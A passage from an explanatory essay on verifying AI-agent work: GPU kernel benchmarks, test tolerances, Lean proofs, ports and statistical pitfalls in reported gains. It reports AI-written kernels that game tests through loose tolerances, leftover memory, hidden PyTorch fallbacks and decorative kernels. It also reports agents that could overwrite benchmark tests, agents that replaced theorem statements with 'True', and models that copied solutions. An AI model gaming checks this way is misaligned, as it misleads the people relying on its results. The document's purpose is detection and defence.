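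Zhang and colleagues changed the values of the inputs but not their sizes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) had already criticised KernelBench for this in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, because its tests never changed the shape of the input or its layout in memory. A computer can store a table row by row or column by column, and a kernel written for one order reads the wrong numbers if the table is stored in the other. When Zhu, Jin and colleagues re-examined kernels that an earlier AI system had produced, they found that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points.

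Neither kind of variation can replace the other. Changing the size would not have exposed the ReLU shortcut, because that kernel contained a proper routine for every other size. But a kernel that works at only one size isn't necessarily wrong. Zhang and colleagues argue that GPU code gets much of its speed from fixing the sizes in advance, and they describe a kernel whose loop was written for exactly 64 channels and which ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. That kernel works in a network that always has 64 channels, but if there were more, it would silently ignore the extra ones. Some of the kernels that Zhu and colleagues count as incorrect may therefore be usable in the setting they were written for.

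The recipient has to decide which sizes kernel (b) must handle and make it stop with an error on any other size. This is especially important if someone follows advice (d) and uses the kernel in a much larger model.

Some wrong kernels pass all four sets of inputs. Of the kernels that passed, 453 were still faster than PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues had two language models read the code of each, reviewed the six that both models flagged, and judged four to be hacks.

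One of the four kernels computes an average loss from a large table of predictions. Each column has one target, 1 or −1, and each entry contributes 1 − prediction × target, or zero if that is negative. The kernel applied the targets to the rows instead. It passed because its average is almost equal to the correct one on random inputs, whatever their scale or sign. A small handmade case exposes the mistake. If both rows of predictions are (1, 0) and the targets are 1 and −1, the correct average is 0.5, but the kernel's method gives 1.

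Another of the four is less clearly a hack. It computes running products along rows of 32,768 numbers and stops once the product is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. On inputs between 0 and 1, this happens within about 150 steps. Zero times any ordinary number is zero, so the output is correct unless a later entry is infinite or not a valid number. The measured speedup of 4.3 is misleading, because the kernel would have to work through the whole row if the inputs were all close to 1. Zhang and colleagues vary the inputs when they test correctness but time every kernel on the original inputs, so their procedure cannot detect a speedup that depends on the data.

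### How much error to allow

A test has to allow small differences between outputs, because computers round after each addition, which makes the result depend on the order of the additions. In common 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. GPU kernels add many numbers in parallel, in an order that suits the hardware. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the resulting error is about 0.00012 for a sum of a million 32-bit numbers.

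KernelBench therefore accepts an output ŷ in place of the correct value y if

$$|\hat{y} - y| \;\le\; \tau + \tau\,|y|$$

where the tolerance τ is 10⁻⁴ for 32-bit numbers and 10⁻² for the 16-bit format that many models use. The first τ on the right is an absolute allowance, which stays the same however small y is.

This allowance is far too large for one of the softmax problems. Softmax turns a row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. The rows here have 393,216 entries, so the average output is 1/393,216, or about 0.0000025. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) report in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* that the largest output is 0.00000402. A kernel that returns only zeros is therefore wrong by at most that much. The permitted error of 0.0001 is about 25 times as large, so the kernel passes. Among the 60 problems that Agarwal and colleagues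 examined, an output of all zeros passes on two at 32-bit precision and on four at 16-bit precision.

Two 16-bit kernels in Agarwal and colleagues' own results had benefited from this. The first cut each row into 384 pieces and applied softmax to each piece separately, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. KernelBench scored it as correct and 1.741 times as fast as the baseline, and for two days they believed it was their best result. The second wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored a speedup of 283 times. They investigated it only because such a speedup is physically impossible for an operation that spends its time moving data through memory. KernelBench's check for cheating looks for forbidden library calls, and neither kernel made any.

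The remedy is to measure the error relative to the output:

$$\frac{\lVert \hat{y} - y \rVert}{\lVert y \rVert} < 0.02$$

Here ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all entries. If the kernel returns all zeros, the ratio is exactly 1, an error of 100%, and the kernel fails. This check alone could overlook a few missing values. If a million entries should all be equal and 300 of them are zero, the ratio is only 0.017. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also require the largest single error to be below 5% of the largest correct value, which catches even one missing entry in this case. They also check how much of the output the kernel wrote, and whether known properties hold, such as softmax rows adding up to 1.

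Zhang and colleagues instead raised τ to 10⁻³ for 32-bit numbers, because the stricter limit rejected correct kernels that add up long rows. Under the stricter limit, the share of single-operation problems that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%, but its average speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25 because the rejected kernels were mostly slow. The choice of tolerance can therefore change a conclusion about speed. With the looser limit, an all-zero softmax output for rows of this length would still pass all four of their tests, because multiplying the inputs by 3 raises the largest correct output only to about 0.000008.

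*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) allows more error when an operation adds more terms. For a sum or a matrix product, it multiplies the absolute tolerance by the number of terms. For softmax, it keeps the absolute tolerance at 0.0001 but tests on shorter rows, where the correct outputs are large enough that a program returning all zeros would fail.

### Whether the new kernel did the work

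Baronio and colleagues found another fault in KernelBench. When a program needs memory for its output, the system may provide a recently used block without clearing it. KernelBench ran the reference just before the new kernel, so the new kernel received the block that still held the reference's answer.

Suppose the correct output is 5, 7, 9, 11. The reference program writes these four numbers to a block of memory and releases it. The new kernel receives the same block, writes 5 and 7, and stops. The 9 and 11 are still there from the reference run, so the test reads the correct output and accepts the kernel, even though it computed only half of the numbers. Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the new kernel first. Using a fresh process for each run gives further protection, because nothing from an earlier run remains in its memory.

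A submission can also get the right answer by calling the existing library. In early experiments with small models, Baronio and colleagues saw submissions that copied the PyTorch code, and others that tried a faulty kernel and switched to PyTorch when it crashed. Training reinforced this behavior, because such submissions were often the only ones to earn a reward while a model could not yet write correct kernels. Baronio and colleagues moved to a stronger model and gave no reward to any submission that contained certain words, such as the commands for catching an error. This rule is easy to apply, but it also rejects submissions that use those commands legitimately.

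KernelGenBench, in which models write kernels for 210 operations in a language called Triton, has a more direct check. After a normal run, the software replaces the submitted kernel with one that does nothing and runs the program again. If the output is the same, the kernel contributed nothing to it. This caught a submission that included a Triton kernel for show but got its result from PyTorch.

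The replacement test doesn't catch a submission in which the new kernel does only part of the work. One submission computed a loss for each element in Triton and left the final sum or average to PyTorch. Removing its kernel would change the output, so the test would miss it. Zang and colleagues caught it by scanning the code for forbidden calls. On Nvidia hardware, they also inspect a log of what ran on the processor. Across six models, these checks stopped 13 submissions when each model had one attempt per operation and 30 when it had up to five.

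Most of these submissions would not have harmed the recipient of kernel (b). Someone who only wants a faster optimizer has no reason to object to a call to a fast library if it really saves time. Access to the tests is a more serious problem. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of programming jobs, kept its test files in a password-protected archive, but Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could overwrite them without the password. The agent could replace every test with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

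### A fair baseline for speed

Recent Nvidia processors contain units called Tensor Cores that multiply matrices much faster than the ordinary units do. A single PyTorch setting lets 32-bit calculations use them, with a small loss of precision. KernelBench timed PyTorch with this setting off, so a submitted kernel that only switched it on seemed to be a large improvement, although any user could have done the same.

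Zhang and colleagues switched it on for the baseline too and tested seven models. Under the original rules, GPT-5.5's kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. With the new baseline and the hidden inputs, the average fell to 0.88, which means the kernels were slower than the baseline. No model reached an average of 1 at any difficulty level under these conditions.

Most of the drop came from the new baseline. On chains of several operations, it lowered GPT-5.5 from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden inputs lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. On single operations, the hidden inputs had more effect, lowering it from 1.37 to 1.17 before the baseline changed. Shortcuts are easiest in simple operations such as ReLU, which Tensor Cores do not speed up.

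AI-written kernels can be useful even when their average speedup is below 1. GPT-5.5 beat the faster baseline on 53% of the problems, and a user can keep those kernels and discard the rest. In 16-bit arithmetic, where PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default, GPT-5.5's kernels for chains of operations were 1.63 times as fast on average. The models had to write each kernel without seeing error messages or timings. An agent that can test and revise all night, like the one in the invented example, may well do better, though it also has more chances to find a weakness in the tests.

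Agarwal and colleagues compared each kernel with the fastest of three baselines, including PyTorch's automatic compiler. The newer GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91.1% of 56 single-operation problems, and 22 of them were faster than every baseline, with a median speedup of 1.235. The two studies used different processors, number formats and problems, so the difference in their results does not measure progress between models.

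The timing itself needs care. Agarwal and colleagues ran each kernel a few times to warm up the processor, then timed 100 runs with a cleared cache, so that no run could benefit from data left by the previous one. Three of their claimed speedups disappeared when they remeasured them this way. They also made the opposite error, withdrawing a real result because one of their timing loops paused between runs and let the processor slow down.

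### The full workload

A faster kernel saves time only in the part of the run that uses it. If an operation takes a share s of the total time and becomes σ times as fast, the fraction of time saved is

$$s\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right)$$

Agarwal and colleagues profiled the training of a language model with 14 billion parameters and found that the optimizer's step took 18.2% of the time. If kernel (b) took the same share of a run, speeding it up by a factor of 1.4 would save 0.182 × (1 − 1/1.4), or 5.2% of the run.

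Their measurement also gives a reason to question the claim that kernel (b) is 1.4 times as fast as the old one. For each parameter, the optimizer in their run had to read the parameter and its slope and write the new value, which moves 6 bytes, or 88 gigabytes for 14.7 billion parameters. They calculated that this should take about 59 milliseconds at the speed of the processor's memory, and they measured 56. That step already ran about as fast as the memory allowed, so no kernel could have made it 1.4 times as fast on the same hardware without moving less data. The claim for kernel (b) is plausible only if the old kernel moves more data than it needs to, for example by reading the parameters several times. The recipient can do this calculation before running any test.

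Across seven workloads, the operations that generated kernels could realistically improve took between 8.9% and 58.2% of the time. The lowest figure was for a 70-billion-parameter language model, which spent 85.9% of its time in matrix and attention routines that experts had already optimised. Agarwal and colleagues project a total saving of about 1.3% for that model and 8.6% for a system that recommends products or content. They calculated these savings from separate measurements, without installing the kernels in the complete models. Running the full workload would also show whether small errors build up over thousands of optimizer steps, which a single-step test cannot show.

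### Tests that reject correct programs

A test can also fail a correct program. Agarwal and colleagues at first measured errors of 140% in three convolution kernels that were correct. Their test had given the reference and the new version different random starting weights, so the two programs were solving different problems. They recommend first running the whole procedure on a kernel known to work, a check that exposed four of the ten measurement errors they made during the study.

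Tests written for ordinary software have the same weakness. SWE-bench is built from real changes in the history of software projects. An AI model has to make each change, and tests then check the result. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these problems that people had vetted. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of them, chosen because models often failed them. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions.

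That is at least 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. The proportion of faulty problems is probably lower among the other 362, because OpenAI had picked problems on which models did badly. If no correct solution could pass the tests for those 82, a model could score at most about 84% without cheating. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the apparent slowdown in progress may have been partly due to faulty tests.

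OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation after finding that about 30% of its tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that tasks taken from real projects can be too strict, too vague or misleading. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a separate audit of the whole set found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. This lower figure may be consistent with OpenAI's, since a task can be broken without being unsolvable. Some tests required the exact class names the original programmers had chosen, which the task never mentioned.

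A high score does not show that the tests are fair. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* gives a best pass rate of 80.3% on the 731 public tasks. If 30% of them are broken, that model must have passed at least 75 broken tasks, even if it also passed every sound one. It may have guessed what the tests required, or some of the faults may not have mattered. Worse, it may have copied solutions. According to The Decoder, the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories. A test that accepts only the original programmer's choices favours a model that has seen them.

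An automated research system is unlikely to detect that it has rejected a correct change, because it discards the change and nobody looks at it again. If kernel (b) fails a test, the recipient should find out why before rejecting it, starting by checking whether the reference passes the same test.

### The port of Bun

Tests are most useful when there is too much code to read and a working program to compare it with. A port rewrites a program for another language or platform and should leave its behaviour unchanged. The July 2026 port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, involved 535,496 lines of code and took 11 days. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about 167 eight-hour days to read that much code.

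Bun already had a test suite, which avoids one of the main problems with SWE-bench, where the tests may require details that the task never mentioned. In a port, the old program's behaviour is the specification, and people had written Bun's tests to describe that behaviour before the new code existed. A test that runs a piece of JavaScript and checks the result works equally well on either version. If the old version passes and the new one fails, the port has almost certainly changed something, and the test shows where to look.

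The suite could not show that the port preserved untested behaviour. Users come to rely on details of a program that its developers never thought to test, including some of its bugs. Faults in memory use may appear only after days of running, and a fault that depends on the timing of two operations may appear once in a million runs. Tests of behaviour also don't show whether the new code is slower, whether an attacker could exploit it, or whether Bun's maintainers can understand it.

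A passing suite is good evidence only if the original tests are intact, so a reviewer of such a port should look first for changed, removed or disabled tests. This takes far less reading than reviewing the port itself. The next step would be to run both versions on a large collection of real JavaScript programs and compare the results. As with the GPU kernel, the old program supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to write them in advance.

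## Proving that a program does what was specified

Tests of kernel (b) cover only the inputs the recipient tried, but a proof can cover every possible input. Someone other than the agent first writes a specification, which states exactly what the program must do. The agent then proves that the program meets the specification for all inputs, and a proof assistant such as Lean checks the proof. If the specification requires the new kernel to return exactly what the old one returns, the ReLU shortcut from the previous section cannot pass, because the proof must also cover negative numbers.

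### A slow and a fast version of one function

Suppose a program has to add up the whole numbers from 1 to n. The slow version below adds them one at a time, and the fast one uses a formula.

```lean
def slow : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 0
  | n + 1 => slow n + (n + 1)

def fast (n : Nat) : Nat := n * (n + 1) / 2

theorem fast_eq_slow (n : Nat) : fast n = slow n
```

The last line is the theorem to prove. The slow version serves as the specification because it is easy to see that it is right. The proof is by induction. Both versions return 0 when n = 0. If they agree at some n, then

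$$\text{slow}(n+1) = \frac{n(n+1)}{2} + (n+1) = \frac{(n+1)(n+2)}{2} = \text{fast}(n+1)$$

so they also agree at n + 1, and therefore at every n. The division never rounds, because either n or n + 1 is even. For n = 1,000,000, the fast version replaces a million additions with three operations.

The theorem is about Lean's natural numbers, which have no upper limit. An unsigned 32-bit number cannot exceed 4,294,967,295, and larger results wrap round, starting again from zero. At n = 65,536 the correct sum is 2,147,516,416, which fits, so a 32-bit version of the slow program returns it correctly. The fast version first multiplies 65,536 by 65,537. The product is too large and wraps round to 65,536, which the program then halves, returning 32,768. The two 32-bit programs always give the same result only if the specification limits n to at most 65,535.

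Details like this make real code harder to verify than textbook functions. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that proved 669 of 672 problems in a benchmark of competition mathematics. The researchers then gave it statements about programs written in Rust and translated into Lean, where a proof may have to show that no number overflows and no loop reads past the end of a list. With 30 minutes for each statement, the system proved 1,054 of 2,000. Some of the generated statements are deliberately false, so the 946 it left unproved probably include some false ones.

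### Speeding up existing software

When an agent speeds up existing software, the old program can serve as the specification, as in the port of Bun. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 189 small Lean functions and asked for faster versions with proofs of equality. It succeeded with 156. The median speedup over all 189 was a factor of 1.12, but a few were much larger. The largest, a factor of 128,292, came from replacing repeated sums with a formula, as in the example above.

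Another function finds the longest rising sequence obtainable by deleting numbers from a list. The original tries both keeping and skipping each number, which can create 2ⁿ branches for a list of n numbers, or about a billion for 30. The agent's version works from the end of the list and records in a table the longest rising sequence that starts at each position, which takes roughly n² steps. It ran more than 4,000 times as fast. The proof was harder than the program because the agent had to relate each table lookup to the original's recursion, for every remaining part of the list and every number that might precede it.

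Few real applications are written in Lean, so Ye and colleagues had agents port programs to it from C, C++, Go and Rust. In 17 of these ports, agents made 92 proved rewrites, which were on average 1.86 times as fast as the functions they replaced. Whole applications ran only 1.12 times as fast as before, since the rewritten functions take up only part of the running time. The optimized ports were still much slower than the original programs and beat them in only 3 of 51 test scenarios.

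The proofs connect each rewrite to the Lean port, but only tests check that the port matches the original program. Across 40 ports, agents reproduced the original's behaviour on 88% of the hidden tests that the originals passed. The proofs also don't cover speed. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which identical programs, timed in pairs, showed an average apparent speedup of 1.12, so they ran nine paired trials in alternating order.

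This method can also make a specialised program safe. The previous section described a fast kernel that works only with 64 channels. Let f be the general program, g the specialised one and P(x) the condition that input x has 64 channels. If an agent proves that f and g agree whenever P(x) holds, then

$$h(x) = \begin{cases} g(x) & \text{if } P(x) \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

equals f on every input. The only cost is checking P(x) on each call.

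### Why GPU kernels are harder

Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, a format that computers use for fractions, the difference can be large. Near 100,000,000, neighbouring numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing, and (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two kernels can therefore be proved equal over the real numbers and still give different results on a machine.

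A GPU also runs thousands of threads at once, and they can interfere with each other. Suppose a total in memory is 5, and one thread has to add 3 to it while another adds 4. If both read the 5 before either writes, one writes 8 and the other writes 9, so the total ends up as 8 or 9 instead of 12. This fault is called a data race, and it may show up in only a few runs.

Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, check a GPU kernel's arithmetic and threads separately. An agent receives a PyTorch program and writes a kernel in CUDA, Nvidia's language for GPU code. One fixed translator turns the PyTorch program into a Lean specification, and another turns the kernel into a Lean program that does the threads' work in sequence. An automatic solver then tries to prove that the two give the same 32-bit result on every input. If the solver fails, a second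 agent either completes the proof in Lean or reports what is wrong with the kernel. VerCors, a verifier for parallel programs, checks the threads. The agent's annotations specify which memory each thread may read or write, and VerCors tries to prove that no two threads conflict and that none goes outside its memory. The agent gets up to five attempts, with feedback after each failure.

The guarantee assumes that the translators are correct and that the sequential program matches the parallel one. The paper's abstract says that Lean's proof kernel always checks the floating-point proofs, but the paper also says that it trusts the solver's results. The floating-point standard does not fix how to round functions such as the exponential, so Browne and colleagues treat the exponential as an unknown function that appears on both sides of the comparison. Their proof for the sigmoid function, 1/(1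 + e⁻ˣ), therefore holds whatever the exponential returns, provided that PyTorch and the GPU kernel use the same one. This may fail if the reference runs on a CPU and the kernel on a GPU.

Browne and colleagues tried 30 KernelBench problems that their translators could handle. Claude Opus 5 produced kernels with a proof of equivalence for all 30 and a proof of thread safety for 23, and 22 passed both checks in the same attempt. The corresponding counts for GPT-5.6 Terra were 18, 23 and 11. Most of Opus 5's failures were in proving matrix products safe, but a failed proof does not mean a kernel is unsafe. In one case, Opus 5's first kernel was already safe, but VerCors could confirm this only after the agent stated the sizes of the memory blocks.

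The check rejected several kernels for faults that Browne and colleagues say ordinary tests miss. Floating-point arithmetic has a positive and a negative zero, and the reference ReLU turns both into positive zero. One rejected kernel replaced only numbers below zero, so it returned negative zero unchanged. A test that subtracts one output from the other misses this because the difference is zero, but dividing 1 by each output gives opposite infinities. Another rejected kernel used a faster, less accurate exponential function.

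A third rejection may have been too strict. GPT-5.6 Terra's softmax kernel found each row's largest number with a function that ignores NaN, the error value for "not a number", whereas the reference passes NaN on. But with an ordinary exponential, the NaN would still enter the row's sum and make every output in the row NaN, as in the reference. The proof could not use this because it treats the exponential as an unknown function.

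These faults are small compared with those of kernels that skip half their work. Requiring exact equality can also rule out fast kernels for matrix products, because the specification fixes the order of the additions and fast kernels often get their speed by changing it. Browne and colleagues were not trying to produce fast kernels. The optimizer's step in kernel (b) may be a favourable case, since a typical optimizer computes each new parameter from that parameter's own numbers. Opus 5 passed both checks on all 11 problems of this kind.

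One could instead prove that the new kernel's error never exceeds a tolerance. This allows reordering, but the tolerance may still be badly chosen. For example, an agent could prove that a softmax kernel meets the previous section's absolute tolerance of 0.0001 even if the kernel replaces every output below 0.0001 with zero.

### A verified compiler

Processors run machine instructions, so a proof about source code also depends on the compiler that translates it. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves the program's behaviour. Its first verified version took about three person-years. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *CompCert4Lean* that one expert directing many AI agents moved CompCert's core from the proof assistant Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The agents proved all 4,908 recorded proof obligations, using only Lean's three standard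 axioms. Three of the expert's 1,071 messages to the agents gave technical direction.

The main theorem states that if compilation succeeds, the assembly program does only what the C program allows. It excludes C programs with undefined behaviour, such as reading past the end of an array. The proof does not cover parsing the C text or the other tools that turn the assembly into an executable file, so Wang and colleagues tested those stages instead. They also assume that the formal descriptions of C and of the processor are correct.

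GPT-6 Astra had 24 hours of working time to improve each version of the verified compiler, the Rocq original and the Lean port. Over 29 small programs, its Lean version reduced the running time of the compiled code by 11.7% compared with the original CompCert, and its Rocq version reduced it by 2.3%. Both versions kept the correctness theorem. There was only one attempt in each language, so the difference may not be due to Lean itself, but the experiment shows that an agent can change a large verified program without losing its proof of correctness.

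The compiler's register allocator, which decides which values to keep in the processor's fastest memory, is unverified. It needs no proof of its own because a verified checker examines its output each time it runs and rejects a bad allocation. A system that changes its own software could use the same arrangement, with unverified code proposing changes and a small verified program checking each one.

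### Specifications that are true but too weak

While porting CompCert, agents translated the theorem statements before most of the proofs. The first review found that the agents had reduced 1,091 statements to `True`, which has a one-word proof. The code had still compiled, and Lean would have accepted that proof for each of these statements. Reviewing and repairing the translation used about 59% of the recorded tokens, the units of text that the models read and write.

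Specifications by human experts have similar faults. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 small programming problems, each with an English description and a formal specification in Lean. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, had three AI systems compare the two and found 80 specifications that were arguably wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed the findings and accepted all of them. Several of the specifications allow useless programs:

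- A program that should answer "YES" or "NO" may always answer "YES".
- A program that should remove the vowels from a text may return an empty text.
- A program that should swap capital and small letters may turn "Hello" into "xQQQQ", because the specification fixes only the case of each letter.

Some specifications are impossible to meet. A common mistake was to write "and" where the meaning was "if … then". A specification for remainders should require that if the divisor p is positive, then the result is the correct remainder. If it requires that p is positive *and* the result is correct, every program fails at p = 0, whatever it returns.

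An impossible specification prevents a proof, but a weak one makes the proof easier. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a program with an accepted proof for 13 of the 17 flawed problems whose type of error tends to weaken the specification, but for only 21 of the other 64 flawed problems. An automated system that keeps every program it can prove meets its specification would therefore tend to keep programs with weak specifications.

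CLEVER tests an AI-written specification by requiring a proof that it is equivalent to the human-written one. This can reject a good specification, because some English descriptions have more than one reasonable meaning. It can also accept a bad one, because two specifications count as equivalent if no program can meet either of them. Sosso and colleagues found two equivalence proofs of this kind.

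One way to test a specification is to try it on programs already known to be good or bad. The specification is too weak if an agent can prove that it is met by a program that always gives the same answer or an empty output, and it is too strong or wrong if a good program fails it. CompCert's main theorem is weak in this sense, since a compiler that refused every program would satisfy it. So is thread safety, because a kernel that does nothing has no data races. Both properties are worth proving, but the recipient also needs evidence that the program does something useful.

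### What can be proved about a neural network

A neural network is also a program, so some of its properties can be specified exactly. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a Lean library in which the same definition of a network is used to run it and to prove theorems about it. The library makes the size of each table of numbers part of the table's type. If one layer produces 512 numbers and the next expects 256, Lean rejects the network before it runs. This check misses some errors, such as swapping the rows and columns of a 64-by-64 table, because the size stays the same.

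Causal masking matters more to someone checking a research result. A language model must not see the text that it is learning to predict. In the attention operation, which combines information from different positions, TorchLean includes the mask M in the definition:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V,M) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V$$

Q, K and V are tables that the network computes from the text, and d is the width of Q and K. To hide later positions, M has −∞ in row i, column j whenever j is later than i, and 0 elsewhere. Softmax turns −∞ into a weight of zero. One can then prove that if two texts agree up to position i, their outputs also agree up to position i. This is a valuable check on an agent's new architecture, because if the agent accidentally broke the mask, the model could use the tokens it is supposed to predict, and its validation loss would fall dramatically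 even though nobody had changed the evaluation code. The proof also has to cover machine arithmetic, where zero times infinity is NaN, so an infinite value at a later position could still corrupt an earlier output.

A proof can also show that two implementations are equivalent. FlashAttention computes attention in small blocks to avoid storing one large table, and TorchLean has theorems that relate this kind of method to the ordinary definition. TorchLean also has a proof that its method for computing gradients, the slopes that training follows, is correct for the networks it supports, under stated conditions on each operation. George and colleagues do not claim to have verified the GPU routines that do the fast computing, so the FlashAttention theorems don't show that a particular routine implements the method correctly.

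Following ranges of values through a network gives bounds on its outputs. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then 2x − y lies between −1 and 2, and ReLU narrows this to between 0 and 2. Repeating this for each layer gives bounds that hold for every input in the original range. The bounds can be loose because the method does not track how values depend on each other. For example, it allows x − x to be anything from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. TorchLean also supports a more precise method that tracks some of these dependencies.

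The claim "this network will learn better" has no usable specification of this kind. "The new optimizer reaches a lower loss than the old one" is an exact statement about two finite computations if the data, settings and seed are fixed. But the only known way to prove it is, in effect, to carry out both training runs, and the result covers only that seed. Proving it this way for the average over all 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds would take about 41,000 years of computing for each optimizer, at five minutes per run.

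A shorter proof would have to derive the outcome of training from properties of the data. Theorem (a) does something similar for convex losses, but no known mathematical description of human language is precise enough to predict which of two optimizers will learn it better. The recipient also cares about text outside the dataset, including text not yet written, and a specification cannot define that text exactly.

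## Deciding whether a measured gain is real

Output (c) of the invented delivery is a log showing a validation loss of 1.000 bits per byte in one run of the old optimizer and 0.990 in one run of the new. The new optimizer may be better, but a measurement fault, a lucky seed, or the agent keeping the best of a hundred attempts could also produce this difference. To find out which, the recipient should check the measurement, repeat both runs with new seeds, count every attempt, test the winner on data the search never used, and report the gain as an interval. The old optimizer may also have been tuned less than the new one, which the next section covers.

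### Faults in the measurement

Checking the measurement comes first because more runs cannot correct a fault that affects all of them. One such fault is a leak that lets the model use the tokens it is supposed to predict, as the broken attention mask in the previous section did.

Maio's *Return to the Competition* describes such a leak in a model-training contest. Maio's entry adjusted a few numbers during the evaluation to suit the last 96 tokens of each window of text, then scored the model on those same tokens. A proof that the mask works would not rule out this leak, because the information came in through the adjustments. A tester can find it by changing one token and running the evaluation again. The predictions for that token and all earlier ones should stay exactly the same, but with this method they may change. Maio then wrote a version that makes its adjustments only on text the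 evaluation has already scored.

The training data may also contain some of the validation data. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured the effect of many such mistakes on up to 2,047 tables of data. It used AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Rescaling the columns using all the data, including the test rows, is a mistake that textbooks often warn about, but it changed the average AUC by less than 0.005. Copying test rows into the training data had a larger effect, especially on models that can memorise single rows. Copies at a rate of 10% raised the AUC of those models by 0.013 to 0.026. Large language models can memorise too, so the recipient of log (c) should search the training text for passages from the validation text before looking for subtler leaks.

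Unequal computing time can produce a large false gain. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared their AutoML program, Orcetra, with two established ones, FLAML and AutoGluon. AutoML programs choose a model and its settings automatically. Each program had a limit of 60 seconds per dataset, and Orcetra won on 57.1% of the 513 datasets. However, Orcetra checked the clock only between candidate models, so it used a median of 120 seconds, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. It also used test scores to choose its final model.

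Zhang and Zhao then enforced the limit from outside, gave each program an equal share of the machine and moved the selection to separate data. On the 143 datasets they reran, Orcetra's share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and its lead over either competitor was no longer statistically significant. They attribute most of the drop to computing time. The original lead over FLAML had a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference) of about 10⁻⁴⁵. This was correct evidence that Orcetra scored higher, but not evidence of why.

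A busy machine has a similar effect. In a later rerun, Orcetra's wins on 131 of the datasets rose from 70 to 91, although its scores on 117 of them did not change. The machine was busier that day, so FLAML and AutoGluon completed less work within their time limits. The agent in the invented example also trains for a fixed time, so the recipient should alternate runs of the old and new optimizers on the same machine and record how many steps each run completes. If the new optimizer completes more steps because of kernel (b), part of the drop comes from speed. That gain would be real, but the explanation in report (e) would be wrong.

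### The winner's curse

Suppose the measurement is sound. *Seed noise* is the standard deviation σ of the loss across runs that differ only in their seed. Here it is 0.002 bits per byte.

An agent that reports the best of many noisy scores will usually report a score that is too good, even if each score is right on average. If two useless variants each independently score one point too high or one point too low with equal probability, the better score is too low only when both are, which happens a quarter of the time. So on average the better score is ¾ − ¼ = ½ point too high. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) derive the general result in *Valuing Winners* from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages.

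The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Let K variants all have the same true loss μ, and let each measured loss be μ + σZᵢ, where the Zᵢ are independent standard normal numbers. The lowest measured loss then falls below μ by an average of

$$\sigma\, m_K, \qquad m_K = \mathbb{E}\,[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_K)]$$

The factor m is 1.54 for 10 variants, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. With 100 useless variants and seed noise of 0.002, the best one therefore looks about 0.005 better than it is. The common approximation √(2 ln K) is an upper bound on m and gives 3.03 for 100 variants.

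The drop in log (c) is 0.010, twice this amount. If the seed noise were 0.004, the best of 100 useless variants would show a drop that large on average. The recipient therefore has to know the seed noise to judge the drop, and a log with one run of each variant doesn't contain it.

The agent ran the old optimizer only once, which adds to the doubt. With noise of 0.002 and an exactly known baseline, a search over 100 useless variants would show a drop of at least 0.010 about once in 35,000 searches. If the baseline is itself one noisy run, this happens about once in 80 searches, mostly because that run can come out too high by chance. Repeating the baseline is the easiest improvement the agent could have made to its log.

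The more variants an agent tries, the more its best score tends to overstate the real gain, so the agent has to report every run that produced a score. A list of only the changes it kept is misleading. If none of 100 variants is better than the baseline, about four will still set a new record by chance, and the list will look like steady progress.

Usually some variants really are better. If the true gains vary around zero with standard deviation τ, again following a normal distribution, the expected true gain of the winner is

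$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2} \times \text{measured gain}$$

When the standard deviations of the true gains (τ) and the measurement noise (σ) are both 0.002, the best of 100 variants appears about 0.0071 better than the baseline, but only half of that gain is real. Choosing that variant is still the right decision.

Berman and colleagues also distinguish choosing a winner from estimating its value. In their simulations, taking the highest scorer kept the loss from wrong choices low, but its score was a good estimate of what it would deliver only when the variants differed a lot. When the variants were similar, cross-fitting gave a less biased estimate. This method picks the winner on one part of the data, estimates its value on the other, then swaps the parts and averages the results. Such corrections also make the estimate more variable, so a manager may no longer be able to tell whether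 the winner beats the existing version.

### How large the bias is in practice

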